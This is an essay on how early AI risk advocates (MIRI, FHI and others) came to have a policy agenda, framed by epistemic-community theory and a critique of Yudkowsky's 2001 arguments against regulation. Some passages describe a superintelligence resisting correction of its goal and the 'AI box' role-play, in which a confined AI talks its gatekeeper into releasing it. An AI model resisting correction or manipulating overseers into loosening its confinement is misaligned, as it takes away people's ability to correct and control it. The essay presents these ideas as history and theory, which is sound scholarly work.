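# How AI risk advocates first acquired a policy agenda

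## Who the early AI risk advocates were and what they believed

AI risk advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They founded their first organisation in 2000. For about fifteen years, its founders and the few academics who came to share their concern asked governments for almost nothing. They spent their money on theory, publications and conferences, and did not campaign for a treaty, a licensing scheme or a limit on research. In the second half of the 2010s, some of them began to study how states and firms could handle advanced AI, and advocates then began to make specific requests of governments.

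The advocates' beliefs about AI risk came before their policy agenda, which is puzzling because anyone who thinks a technology might kill everyone has an obvious reason to want the state involved. It also doesn't fit political scientists' idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts whose shared beliefs come with a policy programme. Part of the explanation may be who the advocates were, how little money they had, and what they thought would go wrong.

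### The organisations and their money

On 27 July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated on its tax forms until 2006 that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The first advocates thus meant to build the dangerous AI themselves, and to build it safely. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around the end of 2012.

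The institute was tiny. *SIAI* (2011), an outside reader's examination of its tax filings, gives a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Three large donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000 in 2007. Staff told Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed them for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the institute spent around $500,000 a year and that Thiel had given $250,000 in the past year. Its expenses in 2024 were $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

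The same interview includes a full list of the institute's activities. Staff were working on the theory of how a program could keep rewriting itself without changing its goal. They were also trying to publish in academic venues to gain standing, and looking for people who might one day join a team to build a safe AI. One of them wanted to assemble a panel of experts on confusing subjects such as nutrition. The list does not mention work with governments. GiveWell had asked for everything, and staff corrected the notes afterwards, so the omission is fair evidence that the institute did little or no such work. Karnofsky, a sympathetic outsider, accepted many of the institute's premises but was "a pretty long way from sold" on its team and approach.

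The second organisation was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, at first for three years. Sandberg, one of its long-serving researchers, counts only three salaried research staff besides the director in the early period in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The main funder, James Martin, provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. Much of the early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants paid for it. Members had worried about AI for years, but it became a major research focus only around 2010, when a chapter Bostrom was writing about it outgrew the book it was part of and became *Superintelligence* (2014).

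According to Sandberg, the Oxford school that housed FHI wanted its institutes to be relevant to policy and was willing to support outreach to policymakers around the world. A lack of encouragement therefore can't explain the lack of requests from advocates, at least at Oxford.

Three more organisations followed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began at Cambridge in 2012, with FHI's former administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director, though the *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch to 2013. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates from 2014. It convened researchers at conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and its first round of grants included $1.8 million for FHI researchers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) traces its origin to a group that the political scientist Allan Dafoe started at Yale in 2016.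 Dafoe brought the work to FHI in 2017, and GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation.

The clearest picture of how these groups divided their effort comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014, and together they spent $1.75 million. CEA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had published the article first, with estimates by type of work:

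| Estimated spending, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical safety research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| AI ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

The table has no row for persuading governments. Its estimates are rough (the industry figures assume $300,000 per researcher), and "AI strategy", which covers research on how the arrival of advanced AI might unfold, may include some conversations with officials. But a sizeable lobbying effort would still have needed its own row. The article lists guidance for policymakers among the gaps that might open up in future.

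### Superintelligence and the hard takeoff

All of these groups reasoned from the possibility of superintelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, including original science, social skills and wise judgment. The definition excluded IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing. It also excluded the scientific community as a whole, which can do what no single person can but is too loosely connected to count as one intellect, since nobody can hold a conversation with it. Bostrom did not predict when superintelligence would arrive. He claimed only that there were no good grounds for assuming a negligible chance of it within the lifetime of some people then alive.

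The advocates thought that a machine able to do research as well as people might soon surpass them. It could design better hardware and improve its own source code, and each improved version would be better at making the next. It could also be copied at almost no cost. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design document, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "hard takeoff" for a jump from human-equivalent intelligence or below to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". Bostrom likewise thought the last stage might take days rather than years.

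Neither of them had the kind of evidence an engineer would ask for. Bostrom expected a fast final stage because the distance from 2003 to human-level AI seemed to him much greater than the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the paper is, in its own words, a "cartoonish sketch". But the belief in a fast takeoff strongly influenced how the advocates thought about institutions. If the takeoff lasted a weekend, no parliament or regulator could respond in time, and the outcome would depend on what the builders had done beforehand.

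### Why the wrong goal was dangerous

In Bostrom's example, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing an AI system's goals and leaves it with only one, to make as many paperclips as possible. In a weak program this would be a nuisance. But a superintelligence could design technologies nobody has thought of and outplan anyone who tried to interfere, so it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would do this without hating people, because its goal doesn't include their survival.

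Bostrom argued that even a highly intelligent machine would not correct a mistaken goal. It would judge each option by how well it served its current goal, and since changing that goal would lead to fewer paperclips, it would resist the change. By the same reasoning, a machine that started with a benevolent goal would have no reason to abandon it, which is why the advocates stressed getting the first goal right.

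Bostrom stated that the argument applies only to a system with a definite, clearly identified top goal. People may have no such goal, and a machine need not have one either. Sandberg reports that *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Bostrom's FHI colleague Eric Drexler, later made a related argument that many tasks have little need for a goal-driven agent and that companies were more likely to build collections of AI services. The standard account of the danger therefore relied on a particular view of how advanced AI would work, which not all the advocates shared.

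In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to test whether such a machine could be kept confined. In a role-play called the "AI box" experiment, he played a confined AI that had to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeepers in both of that year's sessions gave in, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Bostrom cited the exercise as preliminary experimental evidence that confinement might fail. Two sessions between people are weak evidence about machines, but they are relevant to whether a gatekeeper's resolve is enough.

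### Friendly AI and existential risk

If confinement was unreliable, safety had to come from the machine's goals. Yudkowsky called this project "Friendly AI" and used the same name for a machine that resulted from it, meaning a system that could make real-world plans and whose actions would benefit people and not harm them. "Friendly" described the machine's behaviour, and he did not mean that engineers should copy human friendship into software. He ruled out any method that depended on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, because such a method might work for a while but would fail once the system improved.

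Unlike the paperclip machine, which treats its goal as correct by definition, a Friendly AI would treat its goals as hypotheses about what friendliness is, and what its programmers told it as evidence. It would have no reason to resist a programmer's correction, because the correction would help it find out what it was supposed to be doing. This was a plan for a technical fix, and the institute existed to carry it out. Its staff told GiveWell in 2011 that the mission was to ensure that somebody built a Friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one.

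The last shared idea, existential risk, made the project urgent. Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes futures in which people survive but can never escape or improve their conditions. Bostrom also ranked eleven possible sudden ends for humanity by probability, and Yudkowsky pointed out that badly programmed superintelligence came fourth.

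The advocates thus saw AI as one danger among several, and expected it to help with the others. Bostrom worried that people would use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, and thought a well-designed superintelligence could prevent this if it came first. The paper ends by recommending superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". People who held this view feared AI but also wanted it soon, which would be an unusual position for a group seeking regulation.

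### How they differed from other critics of AI

Other researchers in these years studied more immediate harms from computing, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and the replacement of workers by machines. They could point to people whom existing systems affected and ask legislators to extend existing laws on discrimination, data protection or employment. The AI risk advocates were concerned with a machine that nobody had built. In the first sentence of his 2003 paper, Bostrom described the ethical issues of superintelligence as quite distinct from those of current automation and information systems.

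The two groups were still largely separate in 2017. CEA's spending figures leave out people working on near-term AI policy. The article notes that many people from outside the AI safety community had been moving into such work, although its output remained fairly low. One famous exception to the separation was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might put 47% of jobs at risk, which came out of an Oxford programme that Sandberg counts among FHI's own projects. But people worried about jobs made different requests from people worried about extinction, and a government that acted on concerns about jobs would not have specifically addressed the risk of extinction.

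### Chronology, 2000 to 2019

These dates come mainly from the *Timeline of AI safety* and Sandberg.

- 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
- 2001: Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
- 2002: Bostrom publishes a definition and ranking of existential risks.
- 2003: Bostrom publishes the paperclip example.
- 2005: Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford.
- 2006: The Singularity Institute holds its first Singularity Summit, a public conference.
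- 2008: Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* appears, with a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI.
- 2011: FHI holds its first conference devoted to AI.
- 2012: CSER starts at Cambridge.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears. FLI starts work.
- 2015: Researchers meet in Puerto Rico, and an open letter on AI appears. FLI awards its first grants.
- 2016: Dafoe's group forms at Yale. The foundation Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area.
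- 2017: The Asilomar conference produces the Asilomar AI Principles. Dafoe launches the Governance of AI Program at FHI.
- 2018: Dafoe publishes a research agenda for AI governance. FHI and others publish a report on malicious uses of AI.
- 2019: The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opens with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

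## What makes a group of experts an epistemic community with a policy agenda

Whether the early AI risk advocates formed an epistemic community depends on how one defines the term. The standard definition comes from Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*.

Peter Haas wanted to explain why governments sometimes coordinate their policies on technical problems such as pollution. He thought governments often don't know their interests on such problems, so the specialists who explain the problems can influence what governments want. Many theories of international relations assumed instead that a government knows its interests and pursues them with whatever power it has.

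### The four conditions

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who can speak with authority on what their knowledge means for policy. Members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They share principled beliefs, causal beliefs, notions of validity and a policy enterprise.

Principled beliefs are the values that give members a reason to act. Two chemists can agree on how a gas behaves in the atmosphere while only one thinks governments owe future generations protection from it. AI risk advocates hold the principled belief that people must prevent an existential catastrophe.

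Causal beliefs are about what produces the problem, and members use them to work out which policies would lead to which results. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of cholera. Scientists long disagreed over whether a microbe or foul vapours caused it. Once they settled the question in the late 1890s, the international policy community could enact sanitary guidelines for the first time. The AI risk advocates' causal beliefs included the idea of a hard takeoff and the argument that a superintelligence would keep a mistaken goal.

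Notions of validity are the members' own criteria for weighing and testing knowledge. Haas required only that members agree among themselves about what counts as good evidence, and he doubted that outsiders could always evaluate their tests. His father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, had used "epistemic community" for groups that also accept tests from outside. The difference matters for people who argue about a machine nobody has built, because they could meet the younger Haas's condition with arguments that most engineers would reject. They would still need recognised expertise, which he tied to knowledge that society values.

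The policy enterprise is the condition that causes difficulties later. Haas described it as "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems" to which members apply their professional competence, presumably because they think this will improve human welfare.

A group can be an epistemic community even if its members are wrong. Haas was interested in how much political influence such groups have and left open whether their advice is correct.

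### How other groups differ

Haas included a figure that sorts groups by what their members have in common. It consists of two grids, which fit into one table:

| Group | Causal beliefs | Principled beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Consensual | Shared |
| Discipline or profession | Shared | Unshared | Consensual | Unshared |
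| Interest group or social movement | Unshared | Shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Bureaucratic coalition | Unshared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislature or bureaucratic agency | Unshared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Unshared |

"Interests" here stands for the policy enterprise, which Haas glossed as "common interests".

Economists as a whole are a profession. They share methods but want different things, and their ethical standards come from a professional code. A subgroup such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community if its members contribute systematically to concrete projects that reflect their shared views. By the same reasoning, AI researchers are a profession, and AI risk advocates could at most be an epistemic community that overlaps with that profession.

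Interest groups and social movements are hard to tell apart from epistemic communities because they also have shared values and want something from governments. Haas's test was how a group would respond to anomalies that undermined its causal beliefs. An epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. He pointed to a study of whaling in the same journal issue, in which M. J. Peterson separates the whale scientists (an epistemic community) from the managers of the whaling industry (an economic interest group) and the environmentalists (a lobbying coalition). A whale scientist who learned that stocks were healthy would have no reason to keep asking for lower catches, but an environmentalist who objected to all whaling would.

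This test is good in principle but hard to apply. An observer has to wait until a group's causal beliefs fail, and even then Haas allowed members to debate among themselves and reach a revised consensus. From outside, honest revision can look a lot like refusing to give up. To pass, the AI risk advocates would have to leave the debate if they came to believe that advanced AI could not escape human control.

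According to Haas, bureaucracies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets, while an epistemic community uses its knowledge to serve its values. Its members may hold government posts, and often gain influence that way, without becoming ordinary bureaucrats.

The table has no place for a group that shares causal beliefs, values and standards of evidence but has no policy enterprise. Such a group would count as an epistemic community in Haas's grid of beliefs but as a discipline in his grid of knowledge and interests. Haas seems not to have expected this combination, which roughly describes the early AI risk advocates.

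### Why governments turn to experts

According to Haas, decision makers turn to experts because of uncertainty. They may lack information about their situation, or the general knowledge to judge what different actions would lead to. Haas quoted the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that they can at most list the possible outcomes, without estimating how probable each is.

Uncertainty alone often isn't enough to make officials break their habits, because they don't always notice how little they understand. It frequently takes a crisis or shock. A shock also loosens the usual constraints on leaders, because they can no longer tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in power, and standard procedures may stop working. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when a scientific finding reaches the news and alarms the public and politicians at the same time.

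Once officials ask for advice, experts can explain causes and likely effects, including who would win and lose. They can point out how a measure in one area would disturb another, help a government decide what its interests are, and help write the policy. Some officials ask because they want to learn. Others want support for a policy they have already chosen, and can blame the experts if it fails. Officials can also use statistics as an excuse to "wait and watch". Haas noted that the contributors to the issue drew on two schools of thought. Those who followed organisation theory expected leaders to defer to credible technical advice, while those who followed the political literature expected leaders to defer only when the advice served ends they already had.

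### Ozone and nuclear arms control

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), in the same issue, describes a community that met all four conditions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were industrial chemicals used in products such as aerosol sprays. The diplomat Richard Benedick (2005) later told the US Senate that CFCs had passed the customary industrial safety tests, and that nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles above the earth. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported large ozone losses over Antarctica.

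Atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers then pushed for regulation. They gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both to write policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to what Haas called the "capture" of decision-making channels. A chart of the membership, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also Benedick and John Negroponte of the US State Department, which prepared the American negotiating position. Haas thought the community's most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because this changed the situation for every other government and firm.

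The community's supporters acted before they were certain. Haas counted at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes in the stratosphere, but most models included only about 150 or fewer. Modellers projected ozone levels a century ahead, and their results depended heavily on their assumptions. If they assumed that CFC emissions would grow by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%, the predicted effects on public health were 90% greater.

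The policy was nevertheless precise. In November 1986 the State Department set out principles for an international treaty, and its proposals included a way to calculate how much CFC each country consumed:

consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed

Every term is a quantity that factories, customs offices or disposal plants can record, so an outsider with the figures could work out whether a country had kept to a limit. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Benedick reported that people generally consider it the most successful environmental treaty in history. He isn't a neutral judge, because he helped negotiate it, but he also called the outcome "a near thing".

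Ozone was a favourable case because the problem came from one family of chemicals and scientists could measure the damage before the treaty existed. Nuclear arms control resembles AI risk more closely because the experts were trying to prevent an event they had never observed. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler studied the American strategists and scientists who developed the idea of arms control in the 1950s and 1960s. They had no nuclear war between two armed powers to learn from, so they relied on abstract models, including game theory. One of them, the science adviser Jerome Wiesner, had worked on a government study of defence against nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defensive effort, however large, would prevent an enormous loss of life in a major war with the Soviet Union.

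Their theories struck most senior officers as odd because they seemed to imply that American forces should perhaps not even target Soviet ones. The American government still used the ideas as its basis for negotiation. They spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 treaty limiting antiballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles.

Adler also found that the group was less united than Haas's definition might suggest. It was a collection of factions with common ground against intellectual and political rivals. Some scientists who preferred disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. Members of an epistemic community can therefore disagree about the final goal, provided they support the same next step.

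People close to the AI risk advocates have noticed the parallel. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Adler's article and describes the arms controllers as "in many ways similar to the EA community". Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and they have funded much AI safety work. A commenter on the post had already used Adler's work to draw lessons for governing military AI.

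The resemblance has a limit. The issue's conclusion, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992), describes epistemic communities as creating new policies, spreading them between countries, and helping governments select them. The ozone scientists and the arms controllers could do all three because they had a policy for governments to select.

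### What Cross changed

Two decades later, Cross thought that scholars had applied the idea too narrowly, mostly to single cases involving scientists, and had done little to develop it. Critics had objected that epistemic communities have less access to power than Haas assumed, that their members may be advancing their own careers, and that they end up bargaining like everyone else. Claire Dunlop had complained that Haas never made clear which of his conditions matters most.

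Cross's main answer was that epistemic communities are strong or weak, and that scholars should stop treating them as simply present or absent. Strength depends on internal cohesion, which Cross traced to professionalism and proposed to measure by:

- how members are selected and trained
- how often they meet, and how well they get to know one another
- their shared professional norms
- their common culture

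A group can be weak on some of these criteria and still count as an epistemic community. Cross offered the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for others to test, so it can't yet settle any particular case.

Cross also loosened Haas's account of the demand for experts. She argued that uncertainty is almost permanent in international politics, so experts are always at work and can have influence without a crisis. A group may even need to establish itself before a crisis to be heard during one. Members can work inside governments, and their knowledge need not be scientific, so diplomats, judges and military officers can qualify. They may try to persuade companies and other non-state bodies instead of states.

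On this view, AI risk advocates could have become an epistemic community gradually, which would be harder to date than a request to a government.

### A scale from silence to concrete requests

Haas's requirement of "common practices" is much looser than a requirement that the group make demands on governments. The phrase "policy project" came up while the contributors were preparing the issue, but Haas left it out of the formal definition and mentioned it in a note as one of several associated ideas. Adler nevertheless made "a common policy project" the fourth condition. Cross took a similar view, distinguishing epistemic communities from looser groups of practitioners partly because the latter may lack specific policy goals.

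The choice of wording decides the answer for the AI risk advocates. On the loose reading, the Singularity Institute arguably had a policy enterprise from the start. Its staff worked together on a set of problems, and they did it for the sake of human welfare. But they had no policy agenda in the narrower sense of a set of things they wanted governments to do. A scale of five steps separates the positions in between:

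| Step | What the group does | What an official could do in response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Takes no position on government action | Nothing |
| Argued abstention | Gives reasons for not asking governments to act | Leave things alone, for a reason |
| Governance research | Studies how states, firms and institutions could handle advanced AI | Compare options |
| Statement of principles | Declares what developers or governments should aim for | Endorse it |
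| Concrete request | Names an actor, an action and a check | Carry it out or refuse |

The steps are ordered by how much they give an official to act on. Not every group passes through all of them, and a higher step isn't necessarily wiser. A group with good reasons to keep quiet may be doing better than one with a detailed but bad idea. The scale works best on individual documents, because one organisation can publish neutral research and a firm demand in the same month.

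A concrete request must specify who should act, what they should do, and how somebody could check that they had done it. The American proposals on CFCs met all three requirements. They called for the states that would join the treaty to limit CFCs, and the formula for consumption provided a way to check. A full inspection system isn't necessary, but an outsider must be able to tell whether the actor has complied. Otherwise a government can agree to the request, change nothing and never have to admit it. A demand that specifies an actor and an action but no check belongs with statements of principle, with a note that the check is missing.

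The test measures how specific a request is, so a request can pass without constraining anyone who builds AI. For example, "Society should invest more in AI safety" fails because it doesn't specify who should invest or how much. A call for a particular science agency to spend $50 million a year on AI safety passes, since anyone can read the agency's budget, but it would not restrict any AI developer. It therefore makes sense to record separately whether a request would constrain developers.

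A code of conduct for researchers may be detailed, and a professional body may even enforce it, but it does not call for government action. On the narrower scale, it is therefore a statement of principles. Haas could still count it among a community's common practices, and Cross, who included non-state targets, might count it as influence on governance. The code becomes a concrete request if the group asks a government to withhold grants from laboratories that break it and specifies who will inspect them.

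Arguments against regulation are the hardest to classify, because wanting less regulation can also be a policy agenda. Another study in the 1992 issue, which Cross summarises, concerns experts who persuaded governments to include services in their negotiations on freer trade. Those experts wanted governments to remove existing barriers, and a government could do so or refuse. But when someone argues against a law that nobody has passed, the government can comply by doing nothing. Such an argument still passes the test if it asks a legislature to vote down a named bill, because the result can be checked in the voting record. An argument against regulation in general is argued abstention, and the Singularity Institute's 2001 case against regulating AI is an example.

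Giving reasons for not asking for a policy is still different from saying nothing about policy. Haas observed that shared aversions help hold an epistemic community together, including a reluctance to invoke policies based on explanations its members don't accept. People who refuse to ask for regulation because they have a theory of why it would fail are using their causal beliefs to judge a policy, so their answer may change if the theory does.

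## The early argument for research without government

The Singularity Institute was less than a year old when it published a detailed case against asking governments to regulate AI. In the last chapter before the appendix of *Creating Friendly AI*, its 2001 design document, Yudkowsky weighed three policy options. He put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a dangerous technology altogether. He put a plus sign beside selective support, which means speeding up the technology one prefers so that it arrives first.

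The institute's failure to lobby was therefore a choice with reasons behind it, and later events allow a check on several of those reasons.

### Why he wanted AI early

Yudkowsky thought people often treat all existential risks as equally unacceptable, so they will accept too much risk for a small chance of avoiding it entirely. In his example, someone chooses between a 20% existential risk and a gamble with a 95% chance of a 90% risk and a supposed 5% chance of none. The gamble's total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, but many people might prefer it because it offers a chance of no risk. He thought people calling for a ban on AI were making much the same mistake.

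Like Bostrom, he wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules. He added that success with AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than the reverse.

Yudkowsky also saw growing computing power as a reason to hurry. He expected better computers to reduce the ability researchers need to build an AI, because brute force can replace understanding, but he expected the ability needed to make one Friendly to stay about the same. While building an AI takes more ability than making it Friendly, anyone clever enough to build one is also clever enough to make it safe. Once building one takes less, people can build an AI without being able to make it safe. With enough computing power, somebody might even create an AI by accident.

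On this view, the best time to build a Friendly AI is soon after computers become powerful enough, and a policy that slows researchers but not computers makes things worse. Yudkowsky had no measurement of either *a(c)* or *f*, and only hoped that *a(c)* would still exceed *f* when AI first became possible.

### The rules lawmakers would choose

Yudkowsky expected lawmakers to adopt the safety rules that sounded most plausible, which he thought were the wrong ones. Almost all the discussion he had seen was about controlling or restraining AIs. People wanted "unbreakable" or "nontamperable" features, like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He called this the adversarial attitude, because it assumes that the AI wants to misbehave and the engineers must hold it back. His own design needed an AI that wanted to be Friendly and was free to examine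 and correct its goals. He feared that a legislator would see this freedom as a loophole and close it.

This is a good argument against laws that dictate how an AI should work inside. But legislatures can also order companies to run tests, publish their safety plans or pay for the damage they cause, and they don't need a theory of machine motivation to do so. Later laws have mostly taken this route. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither makes anything like Asimov's laws compulsory, so both avoid the mistake Yudkowsky predicted, though they may still achieve little.

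He also used his own theory of Friendliness to judge which rules were wrong. The leading AI systems don't use his design, so it is hard to know whether a law that ignored it would have done any harm. He accepted that Congress might one day understand the theory, but he wanted to see that happen before anyone made plans assuming it would.

### Laws that a court could check

Even lawmakers with the right theory would have had trouble enforcing rules based on it. Yudkowsky compared AI with nanotechnology, for which the Foresight Institute, a think tank, had published safety guidelines. Under one guideline, a self-replicating device should encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error turns the blueprint into nonsense. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a device does this.

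An inspector could also check, with more difficulty, whether an AI had some of the features in *Creating Friendly AI*. But safety also depended on whether the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their values to the AI, and no inspector could see that. Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, or code in self-contained parts. Programmers who understand the idea already try to write this way, and the law could force the others to write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He concluded that nobody could write a law that a court could objectively verify and that would guarantee a Friendly AI.

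A guarantee is a very high standard, and safety measures such as brake inspections are worth having even though they don't meet it. Yudkowsky needed that standard because he thought one unsafe AI might kill everyone, in which case a law that prevented nine disasters out of ten would only delay everyone's death.

A more serious difficulty is that his conclusion covers only laws that require people to build AI safely. Compliance with a ban on building it can be much easier to check, because an inspector can count chips and measure electricity without knowing how an AI's goals work. The AI Act already uses a similar measure, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If dangerous AI needs that much computing, a limit on computing could be both checkable and sufficient. MIRI itself later took up this line of research, and its 2025 publications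 include *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.

In 2001 Yudkowsky's answer to this was that computing power would soon be cheap enough for anyone to have as much as they needed. His case against regulation therefore depends on his case against relinquishment.

### Trusting the best researchers

If the state couldn't make AI safe, someone else had to, and Yudkowsky counted on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He argued that a review board of eminent scientists would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that the board would impose its mistakes on all the others. He also asked why a committee would do better with Friendliness if it couldn't solve the problem of AI.

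But inspectors can be useful even if they aren't better engineers than the people they inspect. A board might notice that a project had skipped a test it promised to run, or hold back two projects that were each cutting corners because of the other.

Yudkowsky also treated willingness to work on safety as largely a matter of intelligence. His analysis of computing power includes a quantity for the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary. But very clever people may reject the idea because they have money or a reputation at stake, or because they honestly disagree with the premises. In *global catastrophic risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains Yudkowsky's later chapter, the blogger Bayesian Investor thought the chapter was probably the most important in the book. The blogger also remarked that few people trying to create an AI seemed to understand the possibilities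 Yudkowsky described, though this was only one reader's impression.

One part of the premise has held up better since then. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, so the people leading the field had accepted that there was a problem, as Yudkowsky hoped. But they kept competing with one another, and accepting the problem did not mean they had solved it.

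The 2001 document also describes a situation in which good researchers would not be enough. Yudkowsky predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of an AI, so a careful project could keep pace with a careless one. The exception was a world with so much computing power that "directed evolution", or automated trial and error, worked as well as deliberate design. Safety would then take most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred.

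Modern AI is closer to this exception than to the hand-built program Yudkowsky had in mind. Developers train a neural network by letting an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers, and they often don't know how the result works. When skipping safety gives a competitor an advantage, the usual remedy is a rule that binds all competitors, but Yudkowsky said only that one would have to hope they all chose to be careful.

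### Politics and a young theory

Yudkowsky didn't want the law to favour any theory of Friendliness, including his own. He expected to improve on *Creating Friendly AI*, and he thought that official approval would replace open argument with a struggle for influence. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how well a project was doing. Lists of design features, test problems and performance measures could help them, but they would also have to use their own judgement. He also objected on ethical grounds, writing that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as a second person tries it.

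The example of liability shows that a law doesn't have to favour a theory. A field can also lose its independence of mind without politicians being involved. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on decision theory partly because Yudkowsky did, argues that too many people deferred to Yudkowsky at once. Benson-Tilsen says this led the field to overinvest in technical research and neglect "social victory" (convincing everyone not to build the technology), but still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject. In the comments, Wei Dai, another long-standing participant, disagrees and lists strategic mistakes that Dai says were obvious at the time.

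These accounts rely on memory, and people who now want a political solution have a reason to regret the years without one. But if they are even partly right, the advocates avoided politics to protect the free exchange of ideas, yet did not discuss politics freely enough among themselves. Outsiders did criticize them, including the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted regulation.

### The reply to Bill Joy

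In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that humanity should give up developing certain technologies, including advanced robotics and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's section on relinquishment is largely a reply to Joy.

Yudkowsky began with Joy's repeated use of "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could also end world hunger, and a lot more easily. In reality, he argued, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI while computers kept improving. AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Anyone who wanted to stop the progress of computers should first try abolishing nuclear weapons, which would be easier because they have few or no civilian uses.

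Yudkowsky thought some bans could be useful without being complete. Enough opposition might keep human cloning rare and expensive, which its opponents would count as a success. But he called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" technologies, for which a ban would fail if anyone developed them even once. He argued that a partial ban would give the lead to people who cared less about safety, drive projects into hiding, and stop academics from sharing what they learned about Friendliness.

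He expected harm even from a campaign that failed to change the law. If the public came to see AI as an enemy, people would find it harder to understand a design based on cooperation. Campaigners would probably not notice such effects, because they wouldn't plan for AI arriving despite their efforts.

Joy had a precedent in biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and most countries banned by treaty in the 1970s. It shows that states can renounce a whole class of technology, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Under Yudkowsky's assumptions, one such violation would make the ban useless.

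So far, his forecast about who would build advanced AI looks wrong. Large companies built the leading systems, spending billions of dollars on specialised chips housed in enormous data centres. Few firms can make the best chips, and in 2022 the United States began restricting their export to China. Governments therefore had something visible to control, contrary to the assumption in the 2001 argument.

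Yudkowsky was right, though, that a given amount of computing keeps getting cheaper. A much smaller group may be able to afford to train a model some years from now that only a giant company can train today. A ban based on computing power would have to become stricter over time, or people would have to use the delay to make AI safe. In 2001, Yudkowsky gave little weight to delay because computing power doesn't make Friendliness easier. But researchers can make progress on safety during a ban, unless it stops their work too.

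### Selective support

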